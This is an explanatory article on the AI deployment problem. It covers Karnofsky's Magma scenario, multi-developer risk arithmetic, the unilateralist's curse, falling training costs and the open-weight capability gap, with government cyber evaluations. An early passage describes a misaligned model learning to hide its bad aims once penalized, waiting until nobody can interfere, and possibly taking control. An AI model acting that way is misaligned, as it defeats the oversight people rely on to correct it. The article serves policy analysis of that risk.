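# The AI deployment problem: keeping safe AI from being outpaced by careless or malicious developers

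## What the deployment problem is

The AI deployment problem is the question of when and how to build and use powerful artificial intelligence while its safety is uncertain and less careful developers may be close behind. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, named the problem in 2022. A developer that hurries may cause a catastrophe with its own system, but waiting may let someone else cause one instead. The problem remains even after a developer learns to build powerful AI safely, because others can build equally powerful AI without the same precautions, and the cost of doing so falls each year.

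An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly, largely by trial and error, until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, requires a very large amount of it. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who steals them has in effect stolen the whole system. Some developers give the weights away. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and can remove any safety training the original developer put in.

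Alignment means making an AI system behave as intended rather than pursue aims of its own. A weak misaligned system might be only a nuisance, but the worry behind the deployment problem is that a more capable one could take control from people and keep it.

### Karnofsky's statement of the problem

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where a single mine could endanger them all. The comparison depends on three premises. The first is that transformative AI, which can automate essentially everything people do to advance science and technology, will arrive fairly soon, by which Karnofsky meant some time this century. The second is that such AI will carry a serious risk of misalignment unless its developers make a special effort. The third is that it will be hard to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

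Much of the argument depends on that last premise, ambiguity. When a developer catches a model misbehaving, it can penalize the behavior in training, and the behavior will usually stop. But the model may have either lost the bad aim or learned to hide it until nobody is in a position to interfere. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, because it is hard to predict how people will treat you once they have power over you from how they treat you while you have power over them. A company acting in good faith can therefore make a model safe enough to sell and still be far from making it safe.

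Karnofsky divides developers into cautious ones, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. Malicious developers, who want to use AI to do harm, need a separate category because evidence of danger may persuade an incautious developer to stop but may encourage a malicious one. The hope is that cautious actors, including governments, will always have enough combined power to contain everyone else. Containing a developer means preventing it from deploying a misaligned system, or preventing the deployed system from causing a catastrophe.

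The problem is a dilemma because containing dangerous AI may itself require powerful AI. If cautious developers give up AI development altogether, incautious ones will probably end up with the stronger systems. A cautious developer therefore has to weigh action risk, the risk that its own deployment causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the risk that someone else's deployment causes one while it waits. In theory, it should deploy when inaction risk is greater, but it can't measure either risk in practice.

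Karnofsky lists six kinds of action that could help:

- Alignment work, carried well past the point where a product is good enough to sell.
- Threat assessment, which means measuring how dangerous AI systems are and showing other developers and governments the results.
- Avoiding races, for instance through deals or mergers between developers who would both rather go slowly.
- Selective information sharing, in which developers spread safety techniques widely, show evidence of dangerous capabilities to a few, and keep the weights from everybody.
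- Global monitoring, in which states look for dangerous projects and stop them.
- Defensive deployment, which means using safe AI, promptly once it is safe, to reduce the harm that other people's AI can do.

Ordinary business incentives produce too little of the security and cooperation that safe deployment requires. A company needs enough security to keep out common criminals, but it may see no profit in the far more expensive kind that would keep out a foreign intelligence service. Two rivals that agree to slow down may face antitrust scrutiny.

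The deployment problem remains even if alignment turns out to be easy. Karnofsky supposes that building a safe, powerful system takes only about 10% more effort than building a dangerous one of equal power. This extra effort is usually called the alignment tax. He still finds the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers might try to build such systems and some of them will not make the extra effort.

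### Magma and IAIA

Karnofsky worked through the problem using a fictional company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Magma's lead, meaning how much later a given rival would reach the same capability, is between six months and two years. The scenario also includes IAIA, an imaginary agency whose name resembles that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty body. It tracks projects that are close to transformative AI and tries to get the dangerous ones censured or shut down. Karnofsky assumes that both organizations are competent, well-meaning and on good terms, which he admits is optimistic.

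In the first phase, nobody has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma uses its lead to work on alignment and guard its weights, looks for deals with rivals, and publishes whatever helps others understand the danger. IAIA monitors the other companies and presses them to behave as Magma does.

The second phase starts once Magma's own systems are both powerful and safe. The danger now comes from other developers' systems. Magma uses its AI to find and patch security holes, detect misaligned systems at large, and develop alignment methods that are easy enough for others to adopt. It also has to keep improving its own models to maintain its lead. Karnofsky avoids saying that Magma has "solved" alignment at this point, because he expects a series of alignment problems, one for each new level of capability. A method that worked for one generation of models may fail for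 the next.

The third phase begins once there is very little risk that anyone will deploy dangerously misaligned AI. The main remaining danger is that people or governments will use obedient AI to seize power.

The transition from the second phase to the third can fail. Alignment may get harder faster than Magma gets better at it, or incautious developers may outspend Magma. Or the offense-defense balance may favor attackers so strongly that a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage in a world full of safe ones. This balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. In Karnofsky's scenario, IAIA responds to such a failure by asking governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force.

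Two forecasters who went through the scenario put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and 56%. They said a few more months of thought might move their estimates to somewhere within 10 to 50% and 42 to 78%, respectively. The first forecaster, who doubted that safe AI could hold off unsafe AI for long, added up guesses for four routes to success: 10% for an unforeseen theoretical insight and 5% for each of three known lines of research. The second forecaster's estimate depends a good deal on the chance, which they put at 10 to 60%, that AI will do what its developers intend without months of special work. Karnofsky's own odds of things going well were roughly even in 2025, according to *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. All of these numbers are personal judgments, and the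 two forecasts concern a company that starts out careful and ahead. The forecasts are useful mainly for showing how much people who accept the same scenario can disagree.

### Three neighboring problems

Alignment is a technical problem that one developer could in principle solve for its own system, while the deployment problem concerns everyone's systems at once. At the start of Magma's second phase, the company has alignment under control for the moment, but the deployment problem is at its most acute.

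Misuse of a safe model is a separate problem, in which a user wants to do something terrible and the model complies. A careful developer can do something about this by choosing its customers and training the model to refuse. It has no such control over models that others have built, or over open-weight models that others have altered.

A deal among careful developers to slow down would not solve the deployment problem, because developers who never wanted to slow down would not sign it. It could still help the careful ones. If two equally careful companies each want to go slowly but hurry for fear of the other, a deal that both trust would end their race. Such races may well occur, and they make the deployment problem worse.

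### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose each of *N* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 4.9% with five developers and about 63% with a hundred. A level of risk that might look tolerable in one company can therefore make a catastrophe about as likely as not, or more likely, when enough companies take it. The 1% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the true figure.

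But developers' risks are probably not independent, because developers read the same papers, hire the same people and use much the same training methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the alignment methods everyone relies on share a hidden flaw, and that each developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. Each developer's own risk is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe changes a great deal.

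| Developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe, independent risks | Same, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |

With a shared flaw, the total can never exceed 10%, however many developers there are. But if the flaw is real, a careful developer who relies on the same methods is exposed to it too.

The formula also gives every developer the same *p*, but the premise of the deployment problem is that developers differ. If four careful developers each carry a 1% risk and one careless developer carries a 20% risk, the combined risk is about 23%. If the four careful developers reduced their own risk to zero, the total would fall only to 20%, because almost all of the risk comes from the careless developer, who is the least interested in reducing it.

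The developers also affect one another, which the simple formula leaves out. A company that hurries may push its rivals to hurry, raising their *p*, while one that deploys good defenses may lower it. Karnofsky's notion of containment depends on whether this second effect can be made large.

### The most optimistic developer decides

The discussion so far has treated a catastrophe as an accident that happens to a developer with some fixed probability. But developers also choose whether to deploy, and when many of them each make that choice, the outcome is biased toward deployment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes the general case, in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone. Each person honestly estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and acts if the answer is yes. Because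 it takes only one person to act, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome for everyone. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and nearly all of them chose not to. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, released some in 1859, and rabbits became a major pest there.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the step has a true value *V*, and each person sees *V* plus a random error. If *V* is negative, a person wrongly sees a positive value when the error exceeds −*V*. If the chance of this is *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* people makes the mistake is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1, so that the step is clearly a bad idea, one person acting alone gets it wrong about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that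 somebody goes ahead is about one half. The group is biased toward action even though nobody in it is selfish and nobody's own judgment leans that way.

A person who knows about the curse can correct for it by estimating the step's value as if everyone else had considered it and declined. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. If there are two decision-makers, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, only on an estimate above 1. If an AI developer thinks its model is safe enough but competent rivals with similar models are holding back, their restraint is evidence that the model may be less safe than it looks. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" along these lines, which people can follow by pooling what they know, discounting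 their own estimates, or deferring to a vote or an existing institution.

The curse also applies in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic participant can block it, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council uses its veto. A pause in AI development that works only if every developer joins would have this weakness.

Critics question how much the unilateralist's curse matters outside a model. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor conformity, since plenty of what now counts as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, builds on that concession and adds that loyalty, punishment and plain difficulty already keep most people from acting alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, finds the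 argument correct but thinks institutions usually keep the problem under control. A chemist who sends a doubtful drug candidate to the next stage does no harm, because later trials exist to catch bad drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters where no such filter exists, that is, with small chances of enormous harm, under-regulated fields and new technologies. He names future AI as a case of all three. That seems right, and it means that a later stage that reliably caught mistaken deployments would weaken the curse for AI.

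Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but AI developers also stand to gain money and power, which should make things worse than in the model. They also assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, which hardly any AI developer believes about its own product.

### "Others are worse"

If a cautious developer is justified in deploying to prevent a worse developer from deploying first, then any developer that believes itself cautious can claim the same justification. Reasoning meant to restrain a race can therefore justify everyone in it. If five developers each sincerely believe that their own system is the safest of the five, at least four of them are wrong.

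Karnofsky warned in 2022 that developers could easily be biased toward concluding that their own systems are safer than others' and that they should therefore go ahead. Because of this bias, he sets a high bar in the Magma scenario for letting the company take a real risk of catastrophe, allowing it only as a last resort when others are about to take a bigger one.

In early 2025, Karnofsky went to work at the AI developer Anthropic, advising it on how to prepare for the risks of advanced AI. He is married to its president, a cofounder, so his family has a large financial stake in the company. He told 80,000 Hours that people should not simply trust him, or anyone else at an AI company, and should judge the arguments with those incentives in mind.

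Karnofsky argues that the other developers are racing willingly. Many do not believe in the risks, and some may not care. He expects that they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and would find it easier to hire. Even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he thinks progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off on balance. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that things may have been different around 2019 to 2021, when there were few serious developers and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed. He said a mass withdrawal ten years ago would have caused a longer delay, though he doubts that anyone would have used the time well. Wiblin's point can also be read as a challenge to Karnofsky's argument, because each company that enters on the ground that others are worse gives the next company another competitor to cite as a reason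 to enter.

The same reasoning now shapes company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the third version of the company's published rules for handling risk as its models improve. Karnofsky led the work on it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy says that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company gave up commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

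Being safer than the competition does not by itself settle whether a developer should take part. Suppose that five developers each carry a 3% risk, again independently, for a combined risk of about 14.1%. If a sixth joins with a risk of only 1%, the total still rises to about 15.0%. To leave the world no worse off, the newcomer has to bring the combined risk of the other five down to about 13.3%. This is a small reduction, and Karnofsky thinks that a company at the frontier can achieve it by inventing cheap safety measures that rivals copy, trying out rules that governments might later impose, and finding out what the newest models can do. But a new competitor may also make the others hurry.

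In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) weighs this sort of evidence and sides against Anthropic. CA23 grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 describes the company's real plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, whereas Magma had at least six months.

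## Why a given level of AI gets cheaper every year

A lead gives a developer time, but it can't permanently keep others from gaining the same capability, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls every year. Chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and better algorithms need less arithmetic for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the combined effect compute efficiency, meaning performance per dollar of training compute. In one of its examples, training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

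Suppose that each year a dollar buys *h* times as many operations as the year before, and that algorithms improve so that the same performance takes *a* times fewer operations. If some level of performance costs *C* today, then after *t* years it costs

*C* / (*a* × *h*)^*t*

The two rates multiply because a developer needs fewer operations and also pays less for each one. For example, if a training run costs $100 million, and algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips 1.4-fold, the same performance becomes 8.4 times cheaper each year. It would cost about $12 million after one year, $1.4 million after two and $170,000 after three, which a small firm could afford.

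Other rates give very different results:

| Yearly improvement (algorithms × chips) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 1.4 | $7.9 million | $630,000 | $50,000 |
| 6 × 1.4 | $12 million | $1.4 million | $170,000 |
| 2.8 × 1.4 | $26 million | $6.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 × 1.4 (chips only) | $71 million | $51 million | $36 million |

The rate for chips corresponds to performance per dollar doubling about every two years, which Pilz and colleagues report for 2006 to 2021. That figure is old, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If chips stopped getting cheaper, sixfold algorithmic gains would still bring the cost down to about $460,000 after three years. The result depends far more on the rate for algorithms, which is much less certain.

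Older cases fit the slower 2.8-fold rate better. Improvements in chips and algorithms together cut the cost of the ImageNet classifier about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. A benchmark, or standard test, usually becomes too easy within a year or two, so no single one can track progress for long. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, and assumed that a model scores 50% when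 the two are equal. Fitting these numbers to all the scores at once put all the models on the same scale.

They then had to separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, which usually arrive together. For this they used three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight models. Within a generation, the models shared a training recipe and differed mainly in how much compute Meta spent on them. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation

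capability = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is the benefit of adding more of them, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms. The average *k* was 0.168, and among the most capable models *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Reaching the same capability therefore took exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute each year. With compute held constant, algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units by which the frontier actually advanced.

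The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from four models in each generation. The two older generations imply yearly gains of fourfold and fivefold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, a result that Ho and colleagues distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. At fiftyfold, the $100 million run would cost about $300 after three years, which is hard to believe. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was ninefold. Sixfold is a reasonable middle value, but it is too uncertain to treat as a measured constant when planning.

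Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run if its research keeps getting more productive.

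In 2021, a dollar bought around 10^17 operations, so 10^26 operations would have cost about $1 billion. If the number of operations a dollar buys grew 1.4-fold each year, the cost would fall to about $190 million after five years, which many companies and most governments could raise.

But the disclosure gives no yearly rate, and it covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a forum thread about it that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more compute (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). If so, part of the saving comes from methods that others don't yet have, and a competitor could not get the same result just by spending $190 million.

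### Why a capability spreads while the leader stays ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of an improvement in compute efficiency, whether it comes from better chips or better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers who already spend the most can reach higher levels.

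To see how they work together, suppose that a dangerous capability would take a $500 million training run today. Three developers have fixed training budgets, and all get every improvement as soon as it exists. The table shows how long each has to wait to afford the capability.

| Budget for a training run | Costs fall 8.4-fold a year | Costs fall 3.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9 months | 14 months |
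| $10 million | 22 months | 34 months |
| $100,000 | 4 years | 6.2 years |

When the smallest developer reaches the capability, the largest can still afford a training run a thousand times bigger. It has stayed ahead throughout and has probably found new capabilities. But all three developers now have the older capability, which can do as much harm as it could when the leader discovered it. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers only needs a model good enough to break into them. A better model elsewhere makes no difference to the attacker unless somebody has used it to protect the hospital.

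The same reasoning applies to misaligned AI. Pilz and colleagues consider a leading developer that correctly judges a model to be uncontrollable and doesn't deploy it. As costs keep falling, more developers can build such a model, and the chance that one of them does rises. The leader's restraint gives everyone else some years to prepare, but only if the leader tells them what it found.

Real developers don't have fixed budgets or equal access to new methods. A growing budget shortens a developer's wait, but the leaders' budgets have grown fastest, which widens their advantage. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The leaders also keep more of their methods secret, which lengthens the waits in the table. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about those of GPT-4. Pilz and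 colleagues expect such methods to spread through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent rediscovery. If a developer releases a model's weights or has them stolen, whoever obtains them doesn't have to wait.

### The "meek models" argument

Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead unless performance has a ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a 2025 paper by MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, argues that the returns to compute diminish so strongly that "meek" models, those with small budgets, will eventually perform nearly as well as the best.

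They measure performance by loss, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. In one standard estimate, the lowest loss that a developer can reach with *C* operations is

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A better model can still reduce the second term, but it shrinks slowly.

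Gundlach and colleagues model two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on a training run. One keeps spending $1,000 per run, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. On these assumptions, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years, to about 0.20. It then narrows to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the bigger spender now pays about $340 million per run. After twenty years, the gap is about 0.01. By then the bigger spender's training run would cost more than $100 trillion, so its spending would have to stop growing long before that, and its advantage would shrink even sooner.

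Under this argument, the small developer still takes until late in year ten to reach the level the big spender reaches in year five, and the delay grows by about eleven months with each further year. But the difference in their performance at any one time shrinks, because the leader's latest improvements add less and less on this measure.

Real-world data give the argument mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model available at any price with the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the two had been narrowing. But when they grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

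Loss may also be the wrong thing to measure. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. According to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to all models approaching the same target, human text, but are unsure whether it holds when models learn from their own attempts at tasks and can go beyond what people have written.

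### Whether performance has a ceiling

The two views differ on whether the kind of performance that matters has an upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the meek-models paper by its three authors and others, gives the general rule. If a measure of performance has a maximum, big and small spenders eventually converge on it, however fast the big spender's budget grows. If it has no maximum, the gap between them usually persists or widens. The exception is a measure that rises extremely slowly with compute *C*, more slowly than log log *C*.

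Performance at the same skill can have a ceiling on one measure and none on another. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the AI's work every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an expensive model eventually loses its advantage over cheaper ones. The second wants the AI to work for as long as possible without going wrong. Tasks can always be longer, so a better model is always worth having.

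A small difference in test scores can mean a large difference in reliability. A model that scores 99% fails once in a hundred attempts, and one that scores 99.9% fails once in a thousand, so the second model can make ten times as many attempts, on average, before it fails. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about ninety times as much training compute.

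Pilz and colleagues expect capabilities to concentrate in some fields and spread in others, which seems more plausible than the same outcome in every field. Forging a convincing voice message has a ceiling, since a forgery that fools everyone cannot get any better. There is no such ceiling when attackers and defenders compete, because each side gains from being better than the other, and Pilz and colleagues note that even a slight advantage can decide who wins in direct competition.

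On both views, a fixed level of capability gets cheaper, so both raise the same worry about access. They differ on how much of an advantage careful leaders will have when that capability spreads. If the meek-models argument is right about dangerous capabilities, a careful leader's best model may be hardly better than what an attacker can use. The leader could still run many more copies, since a large developer owns far more chips.

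### Training, copying and running

The cost of AI can mean at least three things, which fall at different speeds. Developing a model with a new capability for the first time costs much more than the final training run, because the developer also pays for researchers, data, experiments and failed attempts. For that reason, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even if no single run needs to be enormous. The formula at the start of this section leaves out these other costs.

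A later developer that knows what worked can skip many of the experiments, so reproducing a capability may be cheaper than the formula suggests. It can also train its model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because part of the compute behind such a model went into training the stronger one. Copying existing weights costs almost nothing, so once they are public, the only remaining cost is running the model.

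Running costs have fallen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues use a rate of ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they considered. Part of the decline comes from smaller models that match the performance of older, larger ones. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open-source language models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. However, 35% is a low score even for these models, the best of which averaged 52%. Developers may also have tuned some models to the tests.

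Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated what it would take to run harmful campaigns on equipment that anyone can buy. He broke down real cases, including an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and a fraud that cost a company millions of dollars, into the texts, images and voice recordings that a criminal would need to generate. He measured how much computing power it took to generate each of these using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten older data-center chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than even the highest estimate for any of the campaigns.

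This is evidence about computing power more than about whether the campaigns would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough, although he cites an experiment in which open-source models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Fraud and disinformation are also far less harmful than the catastrophes at the center of the deployment problem. The study is most useful as a warning that when a more dangerous capability needs as little computing power, a government could no longer find its users by looking for large data centers.

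Running costs matter more when an attacker needs more copies of an AI. One copy, which a single machine can run, may be enough to help someone plan an attack. A misaligned or malicious AI that has to do the work of thousands of people needs thousands of copies, and therefore a great many chips, which cheap training alone doesn't provide.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculations so far assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, which may be false. Tom Davidson gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the model works on each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in one of 10^25. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this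 possibility but had too little data to test it.

If many improvements are like this, small developers gain less from them than large ones do. In the $100 million illustration, the run in the third year uses 216 times fewer operations than the original. An algorithm that saved a lot at the original size might save little at the smaller one, so the cost would fall more slowly.

The way companies measure algorithmic progress can overstate how fast a given level of AI gets cheaper. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With its old algorithms, the company would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so its algorithms seem to have improved about 3.3-fold. But if it had used the new algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the old ones might have matched the resulting model with 2.5 × 10^25, an improvement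 of only 2.5-fold. If chips also improve 1.4-fold a year, the cost of the $100 million run would fall to about $2.3 million after three years at the smaller rate, or about $1 million at the larger one.

Davidson thinks the correction is small for his question of whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The correction could be much larger for a small developer that wants to reproduce a frontier model with a hundredth of the original compute. A larger correction would mean that capabilities spread more slowly through cheaper training. It wouldn't change how they spread through weights that are already public, because anyone who downloads a model benefits from the large training run that produced it.

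## How long a careful developer's lead lasts

Others will eventually match whatever a careful developer builds. Researchers usually estimate how long that takes from the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. Once an open-weight model has a capability, careless and malicious people can run it on their own machines.

### Measuring the gap in months

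Researchers measure the gap on a given day by finding when a closed model first did as well as that day's best open-weight model. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on a capability index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

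Epoch repeated this comparison for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark data. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is lenient because an open-weight model can pass even if it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average gap rose from four months to six.

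Another analysis from 2026 examined 17 benchmarks separately, nine of them public and eight with private questions. For each benchmark, it counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score, usually in steps of five percentage points.

Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured its general and hacking ability in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suited to novices and some to experts. It also let them attack simulated company networks. A full attack on one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human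 expert about 20 hours.

The table adds two later results listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. One is from a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly, and the other is from Epoch's index of hacking ability.

| Measurement | How far behind the best open-weight model was |
|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
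| Epoch's general index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, general ability, July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | about 7 months |
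| Epoch's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. By AISI's tests, the gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But in the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

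### Why the measurements disagree

Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, because its questions and answers circulate online. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's closed models. On a well-known public coding test, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test, in which models had to rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison. The private test is harder, which may widen the gaps between scores, but the result is still evidence against Z.ai's claim.

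The length of the task matters too. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the 32-step attack and then stalled. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular also found that the model often got through the early stages of a long attack but never finished one. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time gets through 32 steps in a row about 72% of the time, but at 95% per step, that falls to about 19%. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has fewer networks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

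Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, which a lead measured in months doesn't show. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could try about 45 times with V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, which would make up for some of V4-Pro's lower reliability.

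All these figures measure how long open-weight models took to gain abilities that closed models already had. Today's best closed models may keep their lead for a longer or shorter time. AISI warned in July that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had made in April.

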